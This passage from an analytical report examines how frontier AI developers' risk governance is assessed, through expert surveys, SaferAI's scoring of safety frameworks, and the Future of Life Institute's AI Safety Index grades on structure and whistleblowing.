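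Unlike the 2023 respondents, these experts had to pick the ten measures they thought best after rating all 27. The governance package appeared in more than 40% of these selections, but 40% is only slightly above the 37% that the average measure gets if everyone picks ten out of 27. The measures that stood out were pre-deployment risk assessments, third-party audits of models, and the reporting of safety incidents together with the sharing of security information. Risk assessments and model audits were also among the favourites in 2023. Both surveys therefore support the broad conclusion that experts see value in governance structures but put more weight on examining the models themselves.

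No expert survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked about internal audit, board oversight or risk functions at frontier developers. The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri and colleagues, used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers anonymously over several rounds. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), they judged how severe and likely each risk was, who was vulnerable to it, who was responsible for addressing it, and how concerned they were overall.

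The panel placed most of the responsibility on AI developers and on governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. It put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These answers give developers a strong reason to manage risk well, but the panel did not say how they should organise themselves to do so. The remedies that Saeri and colleagues discuss, such as regulation, liability and mandatory insurance, mostly come from outside the company. This was a missed opportunity, because the panel included people who could have judged developers' internal structures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk and governance practitioners from financial services and other large companies among the panel's members.

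A survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, is less directly relevant because its questions were about AI and the global order in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost all of the experts thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI.

### What a better survey would ask

A better survey would require respondents to make trade-offs. It could give each respondent a fixed number of staff posts, say 50, to divide among capability testing, security, internal audit and the risk officer's team. Anyone who strongly agrees with everything would then have to show what they would give up. Uuk and colleagues took a step in this direction by having respondents choose ten measures, but expensive and cheap measures each took one place in the list. Researchers could also ask how many weeks'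 delay to a release a respondent would accept for each practice.

The survey should also describe real designs. Gomez and colleagues set out several choices that a developer would face in creating an internal audit function. Besides deciding what the auditors examine, the company could employ them all itself, combine its own chief audit executive with outside specialists, or hire an outside provider for everything. A questionnaire could offer pairs of designs, for example:

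- an in-house team that audits governance once a year and reports to the board
- an outside firm that checks the evidence before each major release and reports to the chief executive.

If researchers vary these features at random across many pairs, they can estimate how much each one matters to respondents. This method, called a conjoint experiment, would show whether experts care more about whom the auditors report to or who employs them. The 2023 statement on internal audit could not show this.

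Surveys should also include a deadline for each practice and a question about respondents' reasons. Researchers could separately ask developers' staff whether their employer already has the practice in place, rather than assume it is missing because respondents agree with it or because public documents don't mention it.

Comparing groups would take many more people than the 2023 survey, which had 25 respondents from developers. If 86% of one group and 71% of another favoured internal audit, researchers would need about 114 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, even with random samples. Frontier developers may not have enough senior risk staff willing to answer, in which case long interviews with fewer people would be more useful than another survey.

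Schuett and colleagues suggest recruiting people from safety engineering, organisation studies and safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, as well as more junior researchers. Future surveys should also include internal auditors, bank risk officers and company directors, since they have seen which committees get ignored. Auditors and risk officers have a professional interest in recommending more roles like their own, so researchers should report their answers separately.

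## How does SaferAI score risk governance, and what did it find?

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frontier safety frameworks for SaferAI in December 2025, and the median score for risk governance was 20%. Anthropic scored highest, at 49%, and Cohere lowest, at 7%. Most developers described how they decide whether to release a model, but far fewer assigned anyone independent of management to check that decision.

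### How the scoring works

The 65 criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, in which Campos and colleagues adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, and Malcolm Murray is an author of both papers, so SaferAI measures developers against its own view of good risk management. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an aspirational benchmark, so a developer that scores 20% is far from what they would expect in a mature high-risk industry but may still be ahead of most of its competitors.

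The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a developer classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would tell it that it has reached that level.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and monitoring.
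- Risk governance covers who decides, who advises and challenges, and who checks.

Twenty of the 65 criteria concern governance. Each has a short checklist. To score well on the executive risk officer, for example, a developer must describe a manager who advises on and oversees risk management, has enough staff, and does not personally own the risks. The raters then choose one of seven scores:

- 0%: no mention
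- 10%: a bare acknowledgement
- 25%: some information, but sparse
- 50%: decent information with important gaps
- 75%: substantial detail with minor gaps
- 90%: comprehensive detail
- 100%: the highest possible standard.

The steps between scores are smaller at the ends of the scale because the raters wanted to separate a developer that ignores a practice from one that mentions it in passing. The full definitions don't quite suit a study of documents. A score of 75%, for instance, requires implementation to appear "thorough", but the raters looked only at what each developer had written about itself.

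A developer that says it "may consider" an audit scores lower than one that says it "will" commission one. Stelling and colleagues justify this by arguing that frameworks should set a developer's practices before a risk appears, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine them. The rule penalises developers that phrase their plans cautiously and then carry them out, but outsiders can't hold a company to something it only said it "may" do.

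One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the other three dimensions. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between developers. The team read more than 100 pages of frameworks and published over 100,000 words of reasoning and suggested improvements, so readers can see which passage each score rests on. Reviewing a colleague's score is a weaker test than having two people score the same passage separately, which would have shown how often they gave the same score.

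### From 20 criteria to one score

The governance dimension has six parts, with these weights:

- Decision-making (25%): risk owners, a management risk committee, protocols for release decisions, and procedures for incidents
- Advice and challenge (20%): an executive risk officer, an advisory committee, a system for tracking risks, people who can challenge management, risk reporting to executives and the board, and a central risk function
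- Audit (20%): internal and external
- Oversight (20%): a board committee, and any governing body outside the board
- Culture (10%): the tone senior leaders set, risk awareness in daily work, and protection for employees who speak up
- Transparency (5%): what the developer tells the public, other companies and governments about its risks and governance.

The first three parts correspond roughly to the three lines model. One transparency criterion is that developers using this model should say so.

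Criteria within a part count equally, but some parts contain more criteria than others. Internal audit is one of two criteria in the Audit part and makes up 10% of the governance score. The executive risk officer criterion is one of six in its part and makes up 3.3%, so internal audit counts three times as much.

Anthropic's governance score shows how the parts combine. Its averages for the six parts are 43.75%, 39.2%, 50%, 50%, 63.3% and 71.7%. Weighted, they come to:

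0.25 × 43.75 + 0.20 × 39.2 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.10 × 63.3 + 0.05 × 71.7 = 48.7

Anthropic's risk governance score rounds to 49%. It also scored 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, and 41% for risk treatment. Its overall score is the unweighted average of the four, which rounds to 34%. This is the highest of the twelve developers' scores, just ahead of OpenAI's 33%, and the median is 18%.

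Stelling and colleagues chose the weights using their own judgement of what matters most, but the weights make little difference to the governance ranking. If all 20 criteria counted equally, Anthropic, G42 and OpenAI would still come first, second and third, and Google DeepMind, Magic and Cohere would still come last. NVIDIA would overtake Microsoft, and Naver would drop from seventh to ninth.

### The twelve governance scores

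The table gives each developer's scores for the six parts and its total for governance, all as percentages. The audit column is the average of the two audit criteria.

| Developer | Decisions | Advice and challenge | Audit | Oversight | Culture | Transparency | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44 | 39 | 50 | 50 | 63 | 72 | **49** |
| G42 | 54 | 25 | 58 | 0 | 47 | 72 | **38** |
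| OpenAI | 28 | 48 | 25 | 45 | 20 | 53 | **35** |
| Microsoft | 38 | 13 | 30 | 5 | 32 | 58 | **25** |
| NVIDIA | 44 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 37 | **23** |
| Amazon | 34 | 14 | 25 | 0 | 17 | 67 | **21** |
| Naver | 13 | 12 | 5 | 45 | 8 | 32 | **18** |
| xAI | 21 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 37 | **16** |
| Meta | 30 | 21 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 33 | **15** |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 28 | **12** |
| Magic | 19 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 20 | **10** |
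| Cohere | 5 | 6 | 13 | 0 | 7 | 28 | **7** |
| *Median* | 29 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 18 | 37 | **20** |
| *Peer ceiling* | 79 | 69 | 70 | 83 | 72 | 85 | **75** |

Audit and oversight together make up 40% of the governance score and have the two lowest median scores. Developers scored highest on transparency, which has the smallest weight.

Similar total scores can come from very different arrangements. Half of Naver's 18% comes from a single criterion, the board risk committee. More than a third of xAI's 16% comes from culture, where it is second only to Anthropic. That includes a score of 50% for the tone its leaders set, based on sentences such as its statement that it "seriously considers safety and security". xAI scored 10% on protocols for release decisions, which require a company to say who decides and on what basis. A published document can probably reveal less about culture than about any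 other part of risk governance.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all score below the median on governance, despite being at the technical frontier. Microsoft and Amazon, large companies with long experience of corporate governance, score above it but well behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies such as Microsoft may have governance experience that they have not written into their frameworks, or that frontier AI may require different practices.

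The detailed scores in the paper's appendix are a safer source for quoting the results than the main text, which contains errors. The appendix scores reproduce all twelve governance totals exactly. In the main text, a heading attributes board-level risk committee oversight to three developers, but the passage below it explains that one of them, Anthropic, lacks such a committee. The main text also states that eight developers scored 10% or less for protecting employees who speak up, when only seven did. The company summaries place Meta among the bottom three for governance, though it is fourth from the bottom, and credit Google DeepMind for naming three internal safety councils that the latest version of its framework no longer names.

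### Who decides, and who can object

Nine of the 20 criteria match recognisable governance structures or procedures. In the table, "weight" is the share of the governance score.

| Structure or procedure | Weight | Highest score | Developers at 0% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols for release decisions | 6.25% | 75% (six developers) | 0 | 62.5% |
| Management risk committee | 6.25% | 90% (G42) | 9 | 0% |
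| Advisory committee | 3.3% | 90% (OpenAI) | 6 | 5% |
| Executive risk officer | 3.3% | 75% (Anthropic) | 8 | 0% |
| Central risk function | 3.3% | 50% (NVIDIA) | 9 | 0% |
| Internal audit | 10% | 50% (Microsoft) | 7 | 0% |
| External audit | 10% | 90% (G42) | 1 | 10% |
| Board risk committee | 10% | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | 7 | 0% |
| Governing body outside the board | 10% | 75% (Anthropic) | 10 | 0% |

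Developers scored far higher on protocols for release decisions than on the other risk governance criteria. Ten scored at least 50%, and the other two, xAI and Cohere, scored 10%. Once a developer has written down its conditions for releasing a model, it can easily add who applies them. Fewer developers name an owner for each risk. Microsoft scored 75% for delegating authority over risk to designated executives, but seven developers scored 10% or less.

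A management risk committee is a group of executives that meets regularly to decide on risk. Only G42, a technology group based in the United Arab Emirates, scored well on having one. Its "Frontier AI Governance Board" consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, so despite its name it is a committee of managers. Meta got 25% for mentioning a leadership team, and Amazon got 10%.

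Anthropic's zero on this criterion is debatable. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer jointly make the final decision on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, after receiving written reports. The checklist's minimum requirement is "references to executives making risk decisions in a structured manner", which this procedure seems to meet. A score of 25% would have raised Anthropic's governance total by about 1.6 percentage points.

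OpenAI scored highest on advice, with 90% for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews test results, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and recommends next steps to the company's leaders. The group received only 50% as a challenge to management, because OpenAI's leaders "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". Scoring the two roles separately is useful because management can follow every formal step, hear good advice and still release the model, and most descriptions of such committees don't make this distinction.

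NVIDIA and G42 also received 50% for challenge. NVIDIA's score is based on its practice of interviewing its engineering teams to better understand what its models can do and what threats they pose. These interviews should help the company find problems early, but they don't entitle engineers to contradict executives, so the score looks generous.

The executive risk officer is harder to score, because the checklist specifies someone who oversees risk management without owning the risks. The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer include "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". Approving a release is first-line work, but a risk officer belongs to the second line. Stelling and colleagues noticed the ambiguity and gave Anthropic 75%. An officer who can refuse approval may well reduce risk more than one who can only object. But if the same person approves a release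 and oversees whether the company followed its policy, somebody else has to check that decision.

Three other developers, Microsoft, G42 and Cohere, received 25%. Microsoft and G42 each have a chief responsible AI officer, though Microsoft doesn't clearly define the officer's responsibilities. Cohere received credit for its chief scientist, who makes the final decision on releases and so owns the risk, although the checklist is meant to exclude risk owners.

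No developer described a central risk function that coordinates all its risk management. NVIDIA came closest. It scored 50% because its framework describes risk management teams with enough power and skill to step in, but it did not spell out the teams' roles. Even teams with that power can miss risks if no unit combines their findings. Naver got 25% for a "risk management working group". Magic got 10% for a team that develops tests to give early warning of dangerous capabilities, which is closer to a testing unit than to a central risk function.

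Developers did somewhat better on the information such a function would handle. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 75% for reporting on risk to senior management. Both prepare separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer also share their decisions with the board. Amazon scored 50% for specifying who is told when a model crosses one of its capability thresholds: the senior vice president whose team built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. G42 also scored 50%, having promised to give its governance board results at least every six months.

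### Auditors and directors

For internal audit, the checklist requires a body that provides independent assurance and can review risks and controls. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework is "subject to Microsoft's broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit". It didn't score higher because this doesn't specify what the auditors examine. They might test whether Microsoft's safeguards against misuse work, or only check that the required sign-offs were made.

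G42 promised internal audits "to verify compliance with our policy" but received only 25%, because an audit can confirm that a company followed its policy without checking whether the policy controls the risk. Anthropic also received 25%, for internal compliance reviews and for expecting independent checks of some of its security work. Google DeepMind and xAI received 10% each for general references to reviewing their governance or their adherence to their frameworks. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere received 0%. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA presumably have internal auditors because they are listed companies, but their frameworks give those auditors no role in managing severe AI risks.

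Eleven of the twelve developers got some credit for external audit, but six got only 10%. Much of the credit was for checks that covered only part of a company's work. OpenAI scored 50% because it requires outside parties to audit its security and stress-test its safeguards, but it doesn't promise an audit of whether it follows its framework or assesses risks correctly. Cohere got 25% for outside red teams and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into its systems. Amazon's 50% appears in the appendix but not in the main text's discussion of external audit.

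Only G42 (90%) and Anthropic (75%) firmly promised that outsiders would check whether they comply with their frameworks. G42 promised an audit every year. Anthropic's review is roughly annual and covers only procedures, so a reviewer could find that the company had run every required test and written every required report, but would have no duty to say whether the model was safe enough to release.

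Scores split most sharply on board committees. OpenAI and Naver scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, Microsoft and Magic 10%, and the other seven companies scored 0%. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand information. According to OpenAI's framework, "the Board may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy and receives its risk reports, but the policy names no board committee for risk.

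Anthropic recovered those points on the next criterion, scoring 75% because its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, receives the same reports and is consulted on changes to the policy. Google DeepMind got 10% for an unspecified reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and no other company scored. Weighing this criterion as heavily as a board risk committee is odd, because most companies in any industry have no such body, and a right to be consulted and informed is weaker than the OpenAI board's right to reverse a decision. If SaferAI based the whole oversight score on the board committee criterion, OpenAI and Naver would score 90% for oversight and Anthropic 25%. OpenAI's governance total would rise to 44%, and Anthropic's would fall to about the same level.

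### What the peer ceiling means

The peer ceiling is the score a developer would get if it matched the best score any rated developer achieved on every criterion. If *s*<sub>ij</sub> is developer *j*'s score on criterion *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is that criterion's weight, then:

peer ceiling = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> × max<sub>j</sub>(*s*<sub>ij</sub>)

The highest score of any real developer is calculated in the opposite order, by adding up each developer's scores and then picking the largest total. The peer ceiling is never lower than this score and is usually much higher, because different developers lead on different criteria.

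For audit, the best internal score is Microsoft's 50% and the best external score is G42's 90%, which average 70%. No developer's overall audit score reached that level. The same procedure gives 79% for decision-making, 69% for advice and challenge, 83% for oversight, 72% for culture and 85% for transparency. The weighted average of these six scores gives a ceiling of 75% for governance. The ceilings for the other dimensions are 47% for risk identification, 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, and 54% for risk treatment. The overall ceiling is therefore (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) ÷ 4 = 53.75, or 54%, which is three times the overall median.

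Governance has both the highest ceiling and the widest gap between ceiling and median, at 55 percentage points, compared with 22 for risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest the gaps differ because AI developers could copy governance structures that other industries have long used, but mostly have not. In their account, nobody yet knows how to set a numerical limit on the risk from a frontier model, so developers may have little to copy in risk analysis and need to invent new methods.

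The argument is persuasive for board committees and external audit, where at least one developer has written down something close to what SaferAI wants. It is less persuasive for internal audit and the central risk function, where the best scores are 50%. A developer that copied its most advanced peer in these areas would still have important gaps and would need to look to other industries for a complete model.

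The ceiling is also biased upward. It uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, and because scoring involves judgement, the highest score is more likely than the others to reflect generous rating. NVIDIA's 50% for a central risk function may be an example, since Stelling and colleagues say no developer has one. The bias grows as more developers are rated, because adding a developer can only raise the ceiling or leave it unchanged.

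Stelling and colleagues count Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the five developers with the most capable models. Only developers outside this group earn the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, eight of which concern governance. Microsoft leads on risk owners, internal audit and public information about its governance structure. NVIDIA leads on incident procedures, risk culture and the central risk function, and G42 leads on the management risk committee and external audit. Counting only the five developers with the most capable models would lower the governance ceiling from 75% to 61.5%.

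Leading developers might therefore learn from the others. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with less capable models can promise more because they face less pressure to follow through. An annual external audit, for example, is a small burden for a developer whose models rarely come near a dangerous threshold. The scores can't show which explanation is right, or whether a practice that suits one company would work at another.

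### SaferAI's role in G42's framework

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. SaferAI also developed the criteria it used to score that framework. G42 came second for governance and third overall, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

G42's score is poor evidence of how well a developer would do without SaferAI's advice. A framework drafted with help from the people who wrote the criteria is likely to include what the criteria require, and even a strict rater would give it credit for that. SaferAI's help therefore doesn't mean that the raters favoured G42, which also has clear weaknesses in the results, including a score of zero for board oversight.

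Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for external audit but only 25% for internal audit, which seems inconsistent. They scored internal audit low because checking compliance is different from assessing whether controls work, yet the external audits G42 promised also "verify compliance with the Framework". G42 also says it will seek outside experts' advice on its tests and safeguards, but only "as deemed appropriate", discretionary wording that usually lowers a score. Anthropic received 75% for a review with a similar purpose.

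If SaferAI had given G42 75% for external audit, G42's governance score would be 37%, still second. At 50%, it would be 34%, just below OpenAI's. Even if SaferAI had left G42 out altogether, the peer ceiling for governance would have fallen only from 75% to 70%. Most of that drop would come from losing G42's management risk committee, since no other company has a comparable one. The main finding, a wide gap between typical and leading frameworks, does not depend on G42.

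Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable raters can disagree, especially about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Moving between those two scores on internal or external audit changes a developer's governance total by 2.5 points. Differences of two or three points, such as those between Naver, xAI and Meta, therefore mean little. Anthropic's lead of more than ten points over every other developer, and the gap of more than 20 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, would remain after several such disagreements.

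Documents are an especially limited basis for judging developers' governance, because a framework can show that a committee exists but not whether its members ever disagree with the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues reply that developers should document these practices publicly, so a low score is a fair criticism of the document even when internal practice is better.

### The earlier editions

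In its first ratings, from October 2024, SaferAI scored developers from 0 to 5 and counted research papers and system cards, the reports that accompany a new model, as well as frameworks. In July 2025 it switched to percentages and to frameworks alone. By its verbal scale, no company's risk management was then better than "weak". The July and December scores for five developers are close:

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 |
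|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in the second half of 2025, weakening some of their commitments. Stelling and colleagues rescored the affected criteria.

Scores from the first edition can't be compared with those from the later two, even after converting them to percentages, because they are based on different evidence. In 2024, a developer could earn credit for a test it had described in a research paper. From 2025, that test counted only if the developer committed to it in its framework. Press coverage of the July edition reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had received lower scores than in 2024, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind. Some of that movement may reflect real changes in the companies' policies, but a developer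 with strong research and a vague framework would have dropped even if it had changed nothing. Campos said at the time that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

Stelling and colleagues had three reasons for the switch. A framework is a commitment to keep doing something, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once. For example, a 2022 Anthropic paper described an open-ended search for unknown risks, a practice that the company's later framework does not mention. They also wanted to avoid rewarding larger companies for publishing more, and they found system cards too uneven to score consistently, even between models from the same developer. The drawback is that the ratings now leave out some of the best public evidence of what developers have done.

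They intend to keep the method fixed from now on, so that later scores can show whether developers have improved.

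## How does the AI Safety Index grade governance, and what did it find?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published governance grades for nine developers. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-, and four failed. The grades mostly concern a company's legal structure and how it treats employees who report problems. Internal audit, board risk committees and risk officers are graded in a different part of the index, so a developer could introduce all three without improving its governance grade.

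### How the institute builds the index

The AI Safety Index is a report card on AI companies. Its fourth edition (Summer 2026) covers Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The institute chose them by how well their models rank and whether they keep investing in new ones, and it wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Four of them (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) have no frontier safety framework, so there would be nothing to score using SaferAI's method.

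The index has 37 indicators, which are topics on which the institute's staff collect facts. They fall into six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators)
- current harms (9)
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities (4)
- governance and accountability (4)
- information sharing (10).

For this edition, staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent a questionnaire to all nine companies, and five replied (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true.

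Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies, though not every reviewer graded every domain. Each reviewer gave every company one letter grade per domain they covered, and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain grade, then averaged the six domain grades to get the overall grade.

Reviewers' freedom to choose weights can change a grade considerably. Suppose a reviewer thinks a company's legal structure deserves a D and its protection of whistleblowers a B. The company gets a C+ if structure counts for a quarter of the grade, and a D+ if it counts for three quarters. Two reviewers who agree on every fact could therefore give grades a whole letter apart. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how often this happened. SaferAI, by contrast, uses fixed weights and publishes its reasoning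 for each score.

The panel includes machine learning professors and governance specialists, whom the institute selected for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Two of them, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, were also named respondents to the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. The overlap is small, but it means the grades are not entirely independent of the expert opinion the survey measured.

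### How letters become numbers

On the Future of Life Institute's web page for the edition, an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. The two-page summary and the full report use the same values but add plus and minus grades, such as 4.3 for an A+, 3.7 for an A- and 3.3 for a B+. Only this finer scale includes a C- or a D+, so it must be the one used for the published grades.

For example, if three reviewers gave a company a B, a C+ and a C-, its average would be:

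(3.0 + 2.3 + 1.7) ÷ 3 = 2.33

That is a C+. If the third reviewer had given a D instead, the average would be 2.1, a C.

The institute seems to treat each letter's value as a minimum rather than round to the nearest letter. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but its grade is a C+. The other eight overall grades in the scorecard follow the same rule. OpenAI scored 2.28, missing a C+ by 0.02, and got a C, although the full report lists its grade as a C+ in one passage.

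The scorecard gives only letter grades for the domains. On this reading, Anthropic's B for governance means an average of at least 3.0 but below 3.3. An F covers any average below 0.7, so a company can get an F even if some reviewers gave it a D.

Governance makes up one sixth of the overall score. If Google DeepMind raised its governance grade from a C- to a B, its overall score would rise from 2.01 to 2.23, and its overall grade would still be a C.

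### What counts as governance

The governance and accountability domain has four indicators:

- Company structure and mandate: whether the company's legal form, ownership and duties let it put safety above profit
- Whistleblowing policy transparency: how much of its policy on reporting misconduct the public can read
- Whistleblowing policy quality: how well the policy matches international standards and covers concerns specific to AI
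- Reporting culture and track record: what has happened to employees who spoke up.

Three of the four indicators are about whistleblowing. None covers whether the company has an internal audit function, a board risk committee or a chief risk officer. The closest item to an audit, within the policy quality indicator, is whether an outside party certifies the whistleblowing system. All nine companies scored zero on it. Another item covers whether employees can report senior executives through a separate channel, such as to the board's audit committee. The evidence on company structure mentions OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but only as background on OpenAI's restructuring.

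The three risk governance structures appear in the safety frameworks domain instead. One of its four indicators, "Risk Governance", has the same six headings as SaferAI's governance criteria. If a reviewer weighted everything equally, this indicator would make up about 4% of a company's overall score, and audit would make up less than 1%. In SaferAI's rating, risk governance makes up 25% and audit 5%.

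The institute describes the governance domain in two different ways. In its methodology chapter, the domain covers how openly companies share information and whether their public messaging fits responsible governance, which sounds more like the information sharing domain. On the reviewers' grading sheet, it covers whether governance structures and daily operations "prioritize meaningful accountability", and only companies with clear accountability at all levels and strong whistleblowing, legal and oversight systems earn an A. Reviewers received the evidence on all six domains, so a reviewer could reasonably have counted a missing auditor against a company here. But none of the four indicators required this, and the published comments on the domain are almost entirely about whistleblowing.

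### What the questionnaire asks

The questionnaire has 34 questions, though the methodology chapter says 35. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside tests before a release, three about the company's internal use of its models, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams.

The whistleblowing questions cover who oversees the system, whom it protects, how quickly investigators must respond, and whether employment or severance contracts could stop people from raising safety concerns. One asks who can receive a report, and the options include a board committee and a chief compliance or risk officer. Selecting the officer option shows that such an officer can receive reports, but not what else the officer does.

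Only Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI answered these questions in the 2026 edition. Google DeepMind and Z.ai replied that nothing had changed since the previous year and skipped the section. All three companies that answered chose the strongest option on the independence of investigations, which is that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. Of the three, only OpenAI did not tick misleading statements about AI capabilities, for example to regulators, as a concern its policy explicitly covers. It also said some of its confidentiality clauses could limit public disclosure, with exceptions for internal reports and reports to regulators.

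These answers are claims about practice, but a multiple-choice form makes it easy to pick the best option. It would be more informative to ask how many reports about senior managers the company investigated in the past year and what came of them. The institute looks for such figures when it assesses policies, but no company scored points for tracking them.

When asked about internal use, OpenAI said that outside safety tests finished only after it had deployed the model broadly within the company. A framework would probably not have shown this, and the answer is credible because it doesn't flatter OpenAI. Among other things, the index recommends that OpenAI evaluate a model's risks before broad internal use.

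Companies that don't answer the questionnaire are at a disadvantage. Missing information scores zero in the analysis of whistleblowing policies, and completing the questionnaire is one of the indicators in the information sharing domain. A low grade may therefore reflect a company's unwillingness to deal with the institute as well as its governance.

### The Summer 2026 grades

The table shows the grades for governance and for safety frameworks, along with the institute's score for the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy.

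| Developer | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Whistleblowing policy (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 4.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.5 |
| Z.ai | F | D- | 0.0 |
| xAI | F | D | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.5 |

The quality of whistleblowing policies separates the top four companies from the rest, but it doesn't explain the order among those four. Google DeepMind's policies scored almost the same as Anthropic's, but its governance grade was much lower, so the other three indicators must account for most of that difference.

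The evidence on company structure favours Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a growing share of the board and eventually a majority, though a large enough majority of stockholders can change this arrangement. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the business and held shares worth about $130 billion after the restructuring in October 2025. Under structure, the index lists six of the other seven companies only as for-profit.

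This indicator covers whether a company's leaders have a legal reason to accept a costly delay, which SaferAI's criteria mostly leave out. But it is less useful as a guide to what a company should do next. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of a listed company and could appoint an internal auditor for AI risk far more easily than it could change who owns it.

Staff assessed the whistleblowing policies by scoring 29 items in five groups and averaging the group scores. Anthropic scored 10 on every item specific to AI, such as protection for employees who report a breach of the company's safety framework. Companies did worst on checking whether their whistleblowing systems work. None scored any points for monitoring retaliation after an investigation ends or for measuring the system's effectiveness.

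Two of the scores look wrong. Google DeepMind has a 10 on all four items specific to AI, but the published average for that group is 9. With the correct average, its total would be 5.8, slightly above Anthropic's. Anthropic has a 0 for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, even though, according to the evidence on its framework, reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. Correcting that as well would put Anthropic back in first place. The effect on the governance grades is probably small, because reviewers did not have to follow these scores.

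In their published comments, reviewers were more critical of what companies have done. They found that the records of Alibaba Cloud, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI did not match their policies. The clearest case was Meta, which sought and won an arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason.

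Some of the cases have little to do with AI risk. In one, a Google sales employee reported a manager for making sexual boasts to clients and later lost her job. A tribunal dismissed her claims. In another, Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. These cases are weak evidence of how a company would treat an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe, though a company that punishes one kind of complaint may well punish others.

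Z.ai received a lower governance grade than Alibaba, although it has no reported case of retaliation. Alibaba's code of ethics prohibits retaliation, while the institute found no public whistleblowing policy at Z.ai. Reviewers disagreed about how to judge companies with neither a policy nor a scandal. Some saw little to evaluate, and others gave weight to the absence of incidents. Public evidence can't show whether employees had nothing to report or were afraid to report problems. According to the grading sheet, China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, so Chinese companies face less legal pressure to write a policy.

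### Governance grades over time

The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. The Summer 2025 edition followed on 17 July 2025 and covered seven, as Hardin (2025) announced for the institute. The Winter 2025 edition of 2 December covered eight, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The governance grades of five developers changed as follows between the two summer editions:

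| Developer | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B |
| OpenAI | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C- |
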